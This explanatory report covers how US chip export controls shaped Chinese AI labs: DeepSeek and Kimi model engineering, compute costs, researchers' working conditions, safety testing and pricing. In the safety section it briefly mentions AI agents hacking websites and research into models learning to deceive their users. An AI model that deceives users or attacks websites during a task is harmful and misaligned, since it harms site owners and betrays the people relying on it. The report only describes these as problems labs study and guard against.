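Too many word pieces can also go to the same expert, so that the chip holding it falls behind and the other chips have to wait. Earlier developers dealt with this by penalising the model during training for uneven choices, which made it slightly worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for busy experts and raises it for idle ones. The adjustment affects which experts the layer picks, but not how much their results count.

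### Working around slow links

DeepSeek's H800s were installed eight to a server. Chips within a server exchanged data over NVLink, which Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. DeepSeek's engineers achieved about 160 gigabytes a second in each direction with it. The network between servers gave each chip only 50 gigabytes a second.

The engineers spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. If a word piece's eight experts were all in different servers, its data would have to cross the slow network eight times, so the engineers limited each word piece to four servers. The layer adds up the two highest expert scores in each server, picks the four servers with the highest totals, and then picks the eight best experts within those four. The data cross the network once for each server, and NVLink passes them on to the right chips within the server. Because NVLink is 3.2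 times as fast as the network, a word piece can use about three experts in each server without extra delay.

Even with that limit, moving data took about as long as calculating, so chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting for data. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe to do both at once. During training, each batch of text goes forward through the model's layers to produce predictions, then backward to work out corrections to the model. DualPipe pairs a batch going forward with one going backward, so the chip can calculate for one while it sends and receives data for the other.

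DualPipe has drawbacks. Each chip has to hold two copies of its share of the parameters, and 20 of the H800's 132 processing units only move data. Chips are also idle for about two seconds of every 20-second training step, according to figures from Zhao and colleagues.

### Eight-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take up half the memory, and an H800 can multiply twice as many of them per second. But they are less accurate, because eight bits can represent at most 256 different values. Engineers normally scale a whole table of numbers so that the largest just fits. If one number is unusually large, this scaling brings the rest so close to zero that many become indistinguishable. DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an unusually large number affected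 only its own group.

They also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of the running total when it added up 8-bit products. In a test with 4,096 products, this caused errors of nearly 2 per cent. To reduce the errors, they moved the total every 128 products to other circuits on the chip, which keep 32 bits. They left the most sensitive steps, including attention and the choice of experts, at 16 or 32 bits. When they tried the method on two smaller models, the error in predicting text stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

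The actual training run fell well short of the doubling in speed that 8-bit arithmetic allows in theory. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged 343 trillion operations a second. That is 35 per cent of the H800's peak 16-bit speed and 17 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed.

### A smaller memory for long conversations

As a model processes text, it keeps a record of every word piece so far. Each attention step has many parts, called heads, that pick out different information from the text. For each word piece, a head stores a key, used to calculate how relevant the word piece is, and a value, the information the head passes on if it is relevant. Storing keys and values means the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new word piece. But the record grows with the text, and the chip has to read it again for every word piece the model generates.

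V3 has 128 heads in each of its 61 layers, and works with 128 numbers per head. An ordinary design of that size would store, for each word piece,

2 × 128 × 128 × 61 ≈ 2.0 million numbers

At two bytes each, that is 4 megabytes per word piece. A conversation of 128,000 word pieces, about the longest V3 can handle, would need 512 gigabytes for a single user, more than the memory of six H800s.

V3 stores a compressed version. In each layer, it multiplies the word piece's list of numbers by a learned table that reduces it to 512 numbers, and adds 64 more that record the word piece's position. When the heads need their keys and values, the model reconstructs them from the 512 numbers using other learned tables. It therefore stores only

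(512 + 64) × 61 = 35,136 numbers

per word piece. That is 70 kilobytes, or 9 gigabytes for the whole conversation, a saving of 57 times.

The comparison with an ordinary design slightly overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because many developers already saved memory by letting several heads share their keys and values. Llama 3.1 does this and needs 516 kilobytes per word piece, about seven times as much as V3. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, needs 328 kilobytes, nearly five times as much. The saving is still large for a lab that is short of chips, because each chip can serve many more users.

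V3 can also predict the next word piece and guess the one after it, then check that guess while it makes its next prediction. The guess is right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and Zhao and colleagues report that V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast as a result.

### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.576 million for training V3 is an estimate, not the amount DeepSeek paid. The company counted 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, then multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

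The reported number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas and V3's published design to predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million hours, within roughly 10% of what DeepSeek reported. Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters because anyone can download the model, but they must rely on DeepSeek's figure for the amount of text.

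DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million covers only the final training run and excludes salaries. DeepSeek said it had also left out earlier research and the trial runs in which its engineers tested designs and data. If the final run was a fifth of all the computing, as Cunningham suggests is typical, the whole project used about $28 million worth. The figure also doesn't show the upfront cost of buying chips. At $27,000 each, the price that Chinese companies later offered for H200s, 2,048 chips would cost $55 million. The $5.576 million is therefore not comparable to an American lab's annual spending, which covers the whole company.

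### DeepSeek V4: attention for very long texts

By 2026 labs wanted models that could reason at length and work through large collections of documents. V3's compression reduces what the model stores, but the model still compares each new word piece with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next generation, describes two kinds of attention layer that alternate through the model:

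- **Compressed sparse attention.** The model merges the stored entries of a few neighbouring word pieces into one, using weights it learned in training. Merging ten at a time, for example, would turn a million entries into 100,000. A quick scoring step then picks the merged entries most relevant to the current word piece, and the heads look only at those.
- **Heavily compressed attention.** The model merges much larger groups, which leaves so few entries that the heads can look at all of them.

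Both kinds also keep the most recent word pieces unmerged, because nearby words usually matter most.

V4-Pro, the larger version, has 49 billion active parameters, more than its predecessor V3.2. But DeepSeek estimates that when a text reaches a million word pieces, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much arithmetic as V3.2 for each new word piece and 10 per cent as much memory to store its record of the text. V3's record of a text that long would take about 70 gigabytes, most of an H800's memory. V4-Pro's would take roughly 7 gigabytes, if V3.2 stores about as much per word piece as V3 did. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10 per cent of V3.2's arithmetic and 7 per cent of its memory at that length.

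DeepSeek's engineers also returned to the problem of slow links between chips. They divided the experts into small groups, so that a chip computes for one group while it receives data for the next and sends the results of the last. This made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast in most uses, on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. They calculated that each gigabyte per second of link speed can supply data for 6.1 trillion operations per second. At that ratio, Huawei's Ascend 950 needs about 160 gigabytes per second when running at full 8-bit speed, a small fraction of what its links provide. If they are right, link speed, one of the two measures Washington used to restrict chips in 2022, now limits models of this kind much less.

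### Kimi K3: a sparser model that still needed more compute

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model at the time. Its layers have 896 experts and use 16 of them to process each word piece, according to the company's announcement, Kimi (2026). The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters (those used for each word piece), less than 4 per cent of the total. K3's predecessor used 32 billion out of a trillion, according to Moonshot's report *Kimi K2* (2025).

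The last column of this table applies the formula from above.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Word pieces in pre-training | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
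| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

DeepSeek's V4-Flash is the clearest case of a lab getting better results with less compute. It took about a quarter less compute to train than V3, and in DeepSeek's own tests its base version beat V3.2's on most benchmarks.

Moonshot has not published how much text it used to train K3. Cunningham assumed 35 trillion word pieces, the figure for Meituan's LongCat 2.0, and estimated that training took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. His inputs give 6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) = 2.2 × 10²⁵, about a tenth less. Correcting this would shorten his estimate for such a run on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs from 49 days to about 45. The amount of text he assumed affects the total far more than this error does. With K2's 15.5 trillion word pieces the total would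 be 1.0 × 10²⁵, and with 50 trillion it would be 3.1 × 10²⁵.

To save memory, Moonshot replaced ordinary attention in most layers with a method it calls Kimi Delta Attention. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head keeps a single table of 128 by 128 numbers instead of a record that grows with the text. For each new word piece, the head looks up what the table already holds under that piece's key and writes in only the difference between that and the new value. Older contents gradually fade. Even when the text is a million word pieces long, the table has 16,384 numbers, as many as an ordinary head of the same size would store for 64 word pieces.

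A table of fixed size cannot keep every detail, so Moonshot kept attention over the full text in 24 of K3's 93 layers and used Kimi Delta Attention in the other 69, as *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found in the model's published configuration. For a very long text, those 24 layers hold nearly all the stored memory, so K3 needs about a quarter of the memory it would need if all 93 layers used full attention.

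Moonshot says that these changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, though no one else has measured this. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* explains the figure as the improvement in the model for a given amount of training compute. If the assumption of 35 trillion word pieces is right, Moonshot also used about seven times as much compute for K3 as for K2, so more of the progress would have come from extra compute than from better design.

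K3 also needs a lot of hardware to run. Moonshot stores its parameters mostly as 4-bit numbers, but they still take up about 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of 18 H800s, and the company recommends serving the model on at least 64 closely linked accelerators. Very sparse models need more memory and faster links but less arithmetic, which US rules have restricted most consistently. The H20 suited such models because it has plenty of memory and fast links. Chinese chipmakers are less well placed to serve them because high-bandwidth memory is their scarcest component.

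### Did the controls cause the efficiency?

The controls probably made Chinese labs work harder on efficiency, but they explain few of the individual techniques.

The most direct evidence that the export controls had an effect is in the paper by Zhao and colleagues. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips at about $4,400 per connection, compared with about $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network. But it deployed only a little over 2,000 chips, "due to policy and regulatory constraints". Zhao and colleagues do not name the policies, but the US controls are the most likely ones. A lab with eight times as many chips could have trained V3 in about a week, and would have had less reason to spend months making each chip do more.

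The same engineers link some of their decisions to the H800, whose NVLink connections Nvidia had slowed. For example, they wrote that they avoided tensor parallelism because it was inefficient over those connections. In this common way of dividing a training run, several chips share a single multiplication and constantly exchange partial results.

DeepSeek also presents the four-server limit as a response to the H800, but the export controls explain that decision less well. Keeping each word piece's experts in a few servers reduces traffic on the network between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed down. With H100s, NVLink would have been more than twice as fast and the network no faster, so the limit would have been at least as useful. DeepSeek removed it in V4 after reorganising how it divides the work among chips.

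V3's other main techniques, 8-bit training and compressed attention, have even less to do with export rules. The H100 has the same 8-bit speed and 80 gigabytes of memory as the H800, so US labs had as much to gain from these techniques as DeepSeek did.

Liang Wenfeng gave his investors a broader explanation. He said DeepSeek's costs should be lower than those of American labs "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability", in The Low Down's translation. That explanation applies to any need to economize, and the export controls are only one source of that need. Chinese companies also have much less money, and would need cheaper models even if they could buy any chip. Liang had good reason to describe his company's shortage as a strength, since he was speaking to people who had just invested in it.

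Meta's Llama 3.1 fits his explanation. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek and built a simpler model that needed ten times as much arithmetic for each word piece. But Meta switched to mixture-of-experts with Llama 4 in April 2025, even though no chip shortage forced it to.

The basic ideas are also older than the controls, or come from elsewhere. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) records that Google published GShard, a mixture-of-experts model with more than 600 billion parameters, in 2020. Mistral, in Paris, released Mixtral, which has eight experts in each layer, a year before DeepSeek's V3. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss has the same kind of design, and *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) describes work to make it faster. Nvidia offered software for 8-bit training before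 DeepSeek used the format, although Zhao and colleagues say that no large open model had been trained that way. DeepSeek mostly added finer division of the experts, better compression and the engineering to make everything work together in one large training run.

Any company that serves millions of people wants to keep its costs down. DeepSeek set its prices in 2024 at a thirtieth of OpenAI's, according to Hugging Face, and started a price war. A company that charges so little has to reduce the cost of each answer, however many chips it can buy. Hugging Face thinks that scarcity "likely incentivized" the Chinese work on efficiency, but concedes that outsiders cannot compare it with the best American models, whose designs are secret. Some of those models may be just as economical, so outsiders cannot tell whether scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient than American ones.

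### Who benefits from published methods?

Publishing their methods makes it hard for Chinese labs to keep an advantage. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model is worth as much to a lab as doubling its supply of chips. Once American labs use the method too, their supply has in effect also doubled, and the ratio between the two countries returns to what it was. American labs can also combine methods from Chinese papers with their own unpublished discoveries, which Chinese labs don't have access to.

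DeepSeek's method for reinforcement learning (RL), called group relative policy optimisation, takes less memory and computing than the usual method, which needs a second model to estimate how good an answer should be. In DeepSeek's method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the software rewards each according to how much better it is than the group's average. Hugging Face reports that Jerry Tworek, then a research lead at OpenAI, said the method had "in a large way accelerated RL research program of most US research labs".

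The attention methods are also spreading to other labs. AliceAI, a model with 80 billion parameters, uses Kimi Delta Attention in three layers for every one with full attention, the same ratio Moonshot uses. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing an earlier method with Kimi Delta Attention in smaller test models raised mathematics scores by two to six percentage points. This is independent evidence that the method works, and that labs other than Moonshot can benefit from it.

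Chinese labs benefit from published research, mainly one another's. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3's full-attention layers use the compression DeepSeek introduced with V2, and Moonshot improved on V3's way of spreading work among experts. Moonshot's software calculates the right adjustment to each expert's score from all the scores at once, instead of changing it by a small fixed step. DeepSeek in turn trained V4 with Muon, a method for updating parameters that Keller Jordan and others published in 2024 and Moonshot had used for K2. Trial runs take up most of a lab's research compute, so each result that one lab publishes saves the others from repeating the trials.

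DeepSeek's engineers have spent years learning where an H800 loses time, and rivals can't acquire that skill just by reading papers. But AI is taking over this kind of work. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on speeding up kernels late in the model's development. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes a test in which K3 cut the running time of DeepSeek's sparse attention code by 55 per cent. American labs have stronger models than K3 and can use them for the same job, so an advantage based on engineering skill will probably not last long.

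Moonshot does not expect efficiency to make up for a lack of compute. It argues in its K3 report that open-weight developers have spent two years improving post-training on models of around a trillion parameters, and that they will fall further behind the strongest closed models unless they also scale up pre-training. K3 was its attempt to do that, with more than three times K2's active parameters. An investor at DeepSeek's investor meeting mentioned an American model with 800 billion active parameters. If that figure is right, K3 still has about an eighth as many.

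## What does the shortage change in a researcher's working life?

Researchers at Chinese labs have far fewer chips each than their American counterparts, so they test most ideas on small models and wait longer between large training runs. Doctoral students do much of the labs' core work, partly because their universities have too little compute for this kind of research. The US controls have contributed to all of this, but they have much less to do with researchers' working hours. A lack of chips is also probably not the main reason Chinese labs do so little research on the dangers of advanced AI.

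### How labs divide their chips

In late April and early May 2026, a group of American and British writers and AI researchers visited most of China's leading labs. Kevin Xu, one of the group, reported in his newsletter Interconnected that some labs split their chips 3:1:1 among research, pre-training and post-training. Others said research gets about half of their compute. Xu does not name the labs because many of the conversations were informal.

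Suppose a lab has 10,000 H800s and divides them 3:1:1. Research gets 6,000, and pre-training and post-training get 2,000 each. DeepSeek needed 2.664 million chip-hours to pre-train V3, so a run of that size would take

2,664,000 ÷ 2,000 = 1,332 hours

or about 55 days. All 10,000 chips together could finish it in 11 days, but everyone else at the lab would have to stop work. Kimi K3 probably needed about seven times as much computing as V3, so training it on 2,000 chips would take about a year.

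A lab that can afford so few large runs has to try out its ideas on small models first. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, described this at a Beijing conference in January 2026, in a talk translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). His team used a model with 1.8 billion parameters for its pre-training experiments, because it could not run every experiment on one with 7 billion. The saving is larger than those numbers suggest, since a bigger model also needs more text. By a common rule of thumb, developers use about 20 word pieces per parameter, so a test with the small model takes

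6 × (1.8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed could run one small test in about 270 hours. The same test on a model with 7 billion parameters would take 15 times as long. DeepSeek could have run about 10,000 of the small tests with the computing time it used to pre-train V3.

The lab in the example loses two months of work from all its pre-training chips if the main run fails, but very little if a small test fails, so it makes sense to devote a lot of computing time to tests that improve the odds. However, some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. A lab with a hundred times as many chips can check its best ideas on several medium-sized models before it commits to a main run, while a lab with fewer chips has to guess more.

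American labs with far more chips also spend most of their research budgets on work other than final training runs, although Xu presents the large research share as a sensible response to scarcity. When MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, they disclosed their spending on compute for research and development. Epoch AI compared those figures with the estimated cost of training the companies' published models and found that final training runs made up a minority of the spending at both, as they had at OpenAI in 2024. The shortage therefore seems to affect the number and size of a lab's experiments more than the share of compute they receive.

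Chip counts can also overstate the computing power researchers get. Zhang Chi worked in 2025 and 2026 at Seed, ByteDance's AI division, on a team that taught models to prove mathematical theorems. He said in Into Asia's podcast interview *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that the company kept its fastest chips for the pre-training and post-training teams, while others, including his own, used H20s. If the lab in the example gave its researchers H20s, which do about 15 per cent as much arithmetic as H800s, their 6,000 chips would do the work of 900 H800s. Research's share of the lab's computing power would then fall from three-fifths to less than a fifth.

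Lin was even gloomier about how much compute is left for research. He said meeting delivery commitments already took the vast majority of his team's compute, while OpenAI and other American labs put huge amounts into next-generation research. Qwen has more commitments than most labs because it makes many kinds of model and serves Alibaba Cloud's customers. Lin may also have counted tests for the next release as delivery, while the labs that spoke to Xu counted them as research. In that case both accounts could be right, and the shortage most affects research that might not prove useful for years. Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, told the same conference that people in China prefer safer problems, but he blamed the economic environment and culture for this.

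DeepSeek has described a looser system. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), Liang Wenfeng said that anyone with a good idea could use the company's training clusters at any time, and that managers assigned more resources once an idea showed promise. According to ChinaTalk's account of the minutes of his 2026 investor meeting, employees can pursue their own projects as long as compute is available. Liang also told the investors that free exploration "doesn't burn cards", in The Low Down's translation, because it needs ideas. That is true of a first small test, but a researcher whose idea works will soon want to try it on a larger model, which takes more compute.

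### Chips per researcher

At one meeting, the visitors told their Chinese hosts roughly how many chips OpenAI has for each researcher. "Their jaws literally dropped," Xu wrote. He does not give the number, but a rough comparison per employee is possible. *Eight Days in China* (2026), by Matt White, another member of the group, puts DeepSeek's staff at around 300. The 20,000 chips that Liang mentioned to his investors would come to about 67 per employee. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it would have needed some 26,000 employees, several times its actual staff, to have as few chips per employee. OpenAI probably uses a larger share of its chips to serve customers, which would make the gap in research somewhat smaller.

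American researchers also have to compete for chips, though their labs have many more to share out than Chinese labs do. *AI算力争夺愈发激烈,英伟达自家研究团队也“抢不到”GPU* (Goldman, 2026), an article in the Chinese edition of Fortune, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called dividing chips within the company painful. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, told Goldman that his team's biggest complaint was its limited allocation.

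Because of the shortage, researchers see fewer models through from start to finish. Zhang said that ByteDance could complete a full round of pre-training and post-training about once every six months, and that he had heard Google could do it in three. Over two years, that would give Google's researchers eight rounds to learn from and ByteDance's four. The Google figure is a rumour, and Zhang also gave other reasons for Google's speed, including a larger staff and much better internal software.

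Liang has argued that a lab that runs fewer experiments also trains its people more slowly. Researchers develop judgement by predicting what a change will do and then checking, and someone who has to wait weeks for chips gets less of this practice. Liang seemed less worried when investors asked him about the supply of talent. He said the shortage of AI engineers had already eased greatly, and that such shortages usually last only two or three years because so many people get trained. Both could be true, because universities and companies can produce many competent engineers quickly, but people learn to manage a very large training run mainly by working on one.

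### Why students do so much of the core work

Current students made up a large share of the core contributors at the labs the group visited, according to Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Most were doctoral students. The labs call them interns, but they stay for a year or even two, and Xu found they have the same access to data and compute as full-time employees. White estimated the average age of the researchers he met at about 25, and one lab told him it had high-school students on its team.

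University supervisors have a practical reason to let students take placements at AI labs. No Chinese university has enough compute for talented students to develop and publish their ideas about large models, but a placement gives them the chips they need. The labs also let them publish with their universities. Researchers at Moonshot and Tsinghua University, for example, wrote a joint paper on processing users' prompts.

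Public records give some idea of how little compute Chinese universities have. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 AI Chips Impact Chinese University Recruitment of Top Talent* (2025) describes a review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, which found that dozens of universities and research institutes had bought H200s or tried to when Nvidia could not sell them to China. The quantities were small. A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertised that his laboratory had eight H200s. Researchers from Tsinghua, two other universities and a state-backed laboratory used four to train a model that detects AI-generated images.

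Repeating the pre-training of DeepSeek's V3 on eight H200s would take 38 years. One of the 1.8-billion-parameter tests described above would take a day and a half, but a test with 7 billion parameters would take three weeks. A student might need dozens of tests for a thesis. Lin said that a junior colleague persuaded him to release Qwen's 1.8-billion-parameter model because many master's and doctoral students lacked the resources for experiments with 7 billion parameters, and the smaller model would help them graduate on time.

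C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found contracts for at least 56 restricted American-designed chips at Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The contracts were worth about $1.7 million, or $30,000 per chip. One institute bought four A100s, and Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards. C4ADS, a Washington research group that wants stricter enforcement, presents the universities as an important route for restricted chips. But 56 chips are too few for even one serious attempt at training a large model. The true number is certainly higher, because C4ADS counted only the contracts it could find. WireScreen, a business-data company, found that Tsinghua also awarded contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026.

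Some universities have turned to Chinese chips. Shanghai Jiao Tong University installed a cluster of 1,000 Huawei Ascend chips in less than a year, according to Pandaily's *Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei Unveil “Zhiyuan-1”*. If its stated peak of 633 petaflops refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it matches the peak of about 640 H100s. That is a lot for a university, but researchers across the campus have to share it and adapt their software to Huawei's chips.

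The controls make it harder for universities to buy good chips, but money is also a problem. At $30,000 each, even a few dozen would use up a large research grant. American universities are short of compute too, and White thinks the main difference is that their researchers can use government supercomputers, such as those at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

A shortage at universities also can't explain why companies trust students with so much. Lambert writes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer internships, and that interns at Google worry about being kept away from important work. The Chinese labs told the visitors that the field changes too quickly for long experience to count for much. Students arrive without fixed ideas about what should work, and they can absorb a lot of new material quickly. They are presumably also cheaper than senior researchers. White reports that Huawei pays top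 undergraduates up to 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, for each kernel they write for its chips.

The arrangement could weaken universities in the long run. Several students told Lambert that people who had once considered an academic career now planned to stay in industry. Zhang, however, left ByteDance for Peking University in early 2026, although he would have fewer chips there. He said that once the company had built its training software, most of the remaining work was cleaning data, which he found dull.

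### Long hours and free afternoons

Chinese technology companies have a reputation for "996", working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says his employees generally do not work overtime and have no performance targets (Royle, 2026, *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*). He wants assigned work to take up no more than half of their time, and they can use the rest as they like. His reasons were that people under too much pressure cannot do research and that DeepSeek takes on very few projects.

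This is an employer's description of his own company, and it leaves out how tedious some of the assigned work may be. Liang told his investors at the same meeting that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. Lambert heard that researchers at several other labs spent much of their time building the practice tasks that models need for reinforcement learning, because the ones on sale in China were often poor. More chips would not relieve researchers of this work.

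Accounts from other labs conflict, even among people who travelled together. Xu met a researcher who had a fever but felt obliged to spend two days with the visitors. Others were working overtime during a national holiday, and he thought they had probably slept on cots in the office hallway. White visited one lab on a holiday weekend and saw perhaps six engineers. He reports that researchers often arrive at 10 or 11 am and leave at about 7 pm, and calls it a myth that they outwork Americans. He concedes that an empty office is weak evidence, because many people work from home.

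The timing of the trip may explain some of the difference. White counted five Chinese labs that released models in the week of 20 April, and he found Moonshot's staff unusually calm just after their release. A visitor two weeks earlier might have formed a different impression.

Zhang said that he and his colleagues at ByteDance arrived at about 10:30 in the morning and left at 9 or 9:30 in the evening. They had two hours free at midday, when many of them slept, and spent an hour or more at dinner, so they worked between seven and eight hours in a day of about eleven. He felt little direct pressure, but managers judged each team by its scores on standard tests, and he believed that the pre-training and post-training teams had a much harder time. Lin said that his colleagues had been working too hard on Qwen3 and that he did not want them to suffer so much.

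Chip controls could lengthen or shorten these hours. Adapting models to Chinese chips adds work, while waiting for a free machine can leave a researcher with little to do. Xu thinks the shortage has made a heavy workload worse, but he gives no example of anyone staying late because of it. Competition and habit explain the long hours better. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, called 996 a "great blessing" in 2019, and China outlawed the schedule in 2021, a year before the first controls. Royle reports that investors in American and European start-ups have since begun to recommend it, although their companies can buy any chip they can afford. DeepSeek's shorter hours also suggest that a lab can be short of chips without overworking its staff.

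### Does scarce compute reduce safety testing?

At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, several people told Graylin that the US controls make Chinese AI less safe. Graylin and colleagues report their argument that a lab short of compute has less to spare for testing its models and is more likely to cut corners. The people he spoke to said Washington would let Chinese labs have more chips if it really cared about safety. Graylin does not name a lab that dropped or shortened a test for this reason. Some of the people making the argument would benefit from looser controls, and the request he heard most often was for Washington to take companies off its restriction lists.

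Basic safety testing does not take much compute. Suppose Moonshot gave Kimi K3 10,000 test tasks, in which the model tries to break into computers or to help someone make a weapon, and it processed 100,000 word pieces on each. At two operations per active parameter for each word piece, the total would be

2 × (104 × 10⁹) × (10,000 × 100,000) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs

That is about a hundred-thousandth of the estimated computing used to pre-train K3. Even if each ran at a tenth of an H100's 16-bit speed, the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends for running the model could finish in about nine hours. People would need much longer to write good tests and study the results.

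Other kinds of safety research do need many chips. To find out how a model learns to deceive its users, for example, researchers may have to train many versions of it on different data. A lab that is short of chips for its next release could reasonably put off such work. The argument Graylin heard is therefore more convincing for research on future dangers than for testing finished models.

According to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, Moonshot staff told visitors in spring that AI safety research was "overrated" and that, with so little compute, they had little need to study the dangers of superintelligence. The two reasons are hard to separate, but calling the research overrated suggests that they lacked interest as well as chips.

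The same newsletter reports that every lab on the trip, including those with a lot of compute, tended to put off such problems. This is the best evidence that priorities matter more than chips, although the visitors met only a few people at each company. Liang's meeting with investors also suggests this. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of advanced AI never came up in four hours, though the investors may not have asked.

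Chinese labs work on safety problems that affect their current products. White found that most of the major labs employ safety researchers, who concentrate on moderating content, complying with regulations and preventing misuse. A developer of AI agents told the visitors that the hardest problem was stopping an agent from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety rules, drawing partly on the work of METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Competition makes this work harder because it pushes companies to release their agents quickly.

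Government policy helps explain why they do not go much further. Graylin's contacts close to Chinese regulators said that officials use "safety" mainly to mean security and control of information. Labs generally treat safety as a matter of following rules that they already find burdensome. Xu heard researchers say that AI should not do harm, but that preventing harm was the government's job.

Labs find time for work they consider essential. An engineer at Z.ai told White that he has a month before each release to make sure the model runs well on widely used open-source software. If Washington allowed more chips into China, the labs would probably use most of them for larger training runs and for serving more customers, unless regulators also required more safety tests.

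## How has the shortage changed what companies sell, release and borrow?

Chinese labs that could not serve everyone closed sign-ups, capped heavy users and raised prices in 2026. The shortage also gives them a reason to publish their models' weights, since other companies can then run the models on their own chips. It gives them a reason to train on answers from American models, too. It explains much less about their stock listings and search for foreign customers, which have more to do with money and a home market where few people pay for software.

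### Closed sign-ups and higher prices

Chinese chatbots were running short of computing power well before 2026. In spring 2024 a rush of new users knocked Moonshot's Kimi offline for at least two days, according to Jiang's *Outage hits Chinese chatbot of tech unicorn Moonshot AI*. That June, *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024) cited a report by The Information that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were making corporate customers with heavy needs wait in line. In early 2025 DeepSeek cut its prices by up to 75 per cent between 12.30 am and 8.30 am to shift use away from the daytime, when its servers were struggling (Chen, *AI by night*).

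Z.ai was the first to ration in 2026. Demand for its GLM-4.7 model was so high that the company temporarily limited new sign-ups to 20 per cent of the normal number, according to the blog of the software company remio. On 12 February it raised the price of its subscription for programmers by at least 30 per cent for new customers, as Li and Cash (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*. In April it raised prices again, but only abroad, where the cheapest plan went from about $10 to $18 a month. It also stopped renewing old plans with no weekly limit. On some later plans, work on weekday afternoons uses up a subscriber's allowance three times as fast as work at night.

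Businesses mostly pay for Z.ai's models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model. Z.ai charges them for each word piece. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company said its average API price had risen by about 101 per cent since January while usage had grown more than 40 times. It also said the cost of processing each word piece had fallen by 80 per cent, which it credited to a cluster of over 100,000 Chinese chips.

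Z.ai kept about 19 per cent of its API revenue after the direct costs of the service in 2025, and 24.6 per cent in the first half of 2026. If it had doubled its prices and cut its costs by four-fifths across the whole business, it would have kept about 92 per cent. Much of the improvement in prices and costs therefore probably came after June, or applied to only some of its models. GLM-5.3-Flash, the first model Z.ai served to very large numbers of users entirely on Chinese chips, came out in August.

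DeepSeek raised its prices most sharply. When it released a preview of V4 in April, it said that a shortage of high-end computing power severely limited how much work V4-Pro could handle, according to a translation in China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened*. It expected to cut V4-Pro's price substantially once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in large numbers in the second half of the year. In August it did the opposite. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, gives the old prices, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the new ones:

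| Price per million word pieces of output | Before 16 August | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| V4-Pro | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |

The largest price increase was for "cached" text, which DeepSeek's servers have recently processed and stored. AI agents use a lot of it because they send the same instructions and documents again at each step of a task. For V4-Pro, the peak price rose twelvefold, from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million word pieces, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). DeepSeek also limits customers to 500 simultaneous requests on V4-Pro, compared with 2,500 on V4-Flash.

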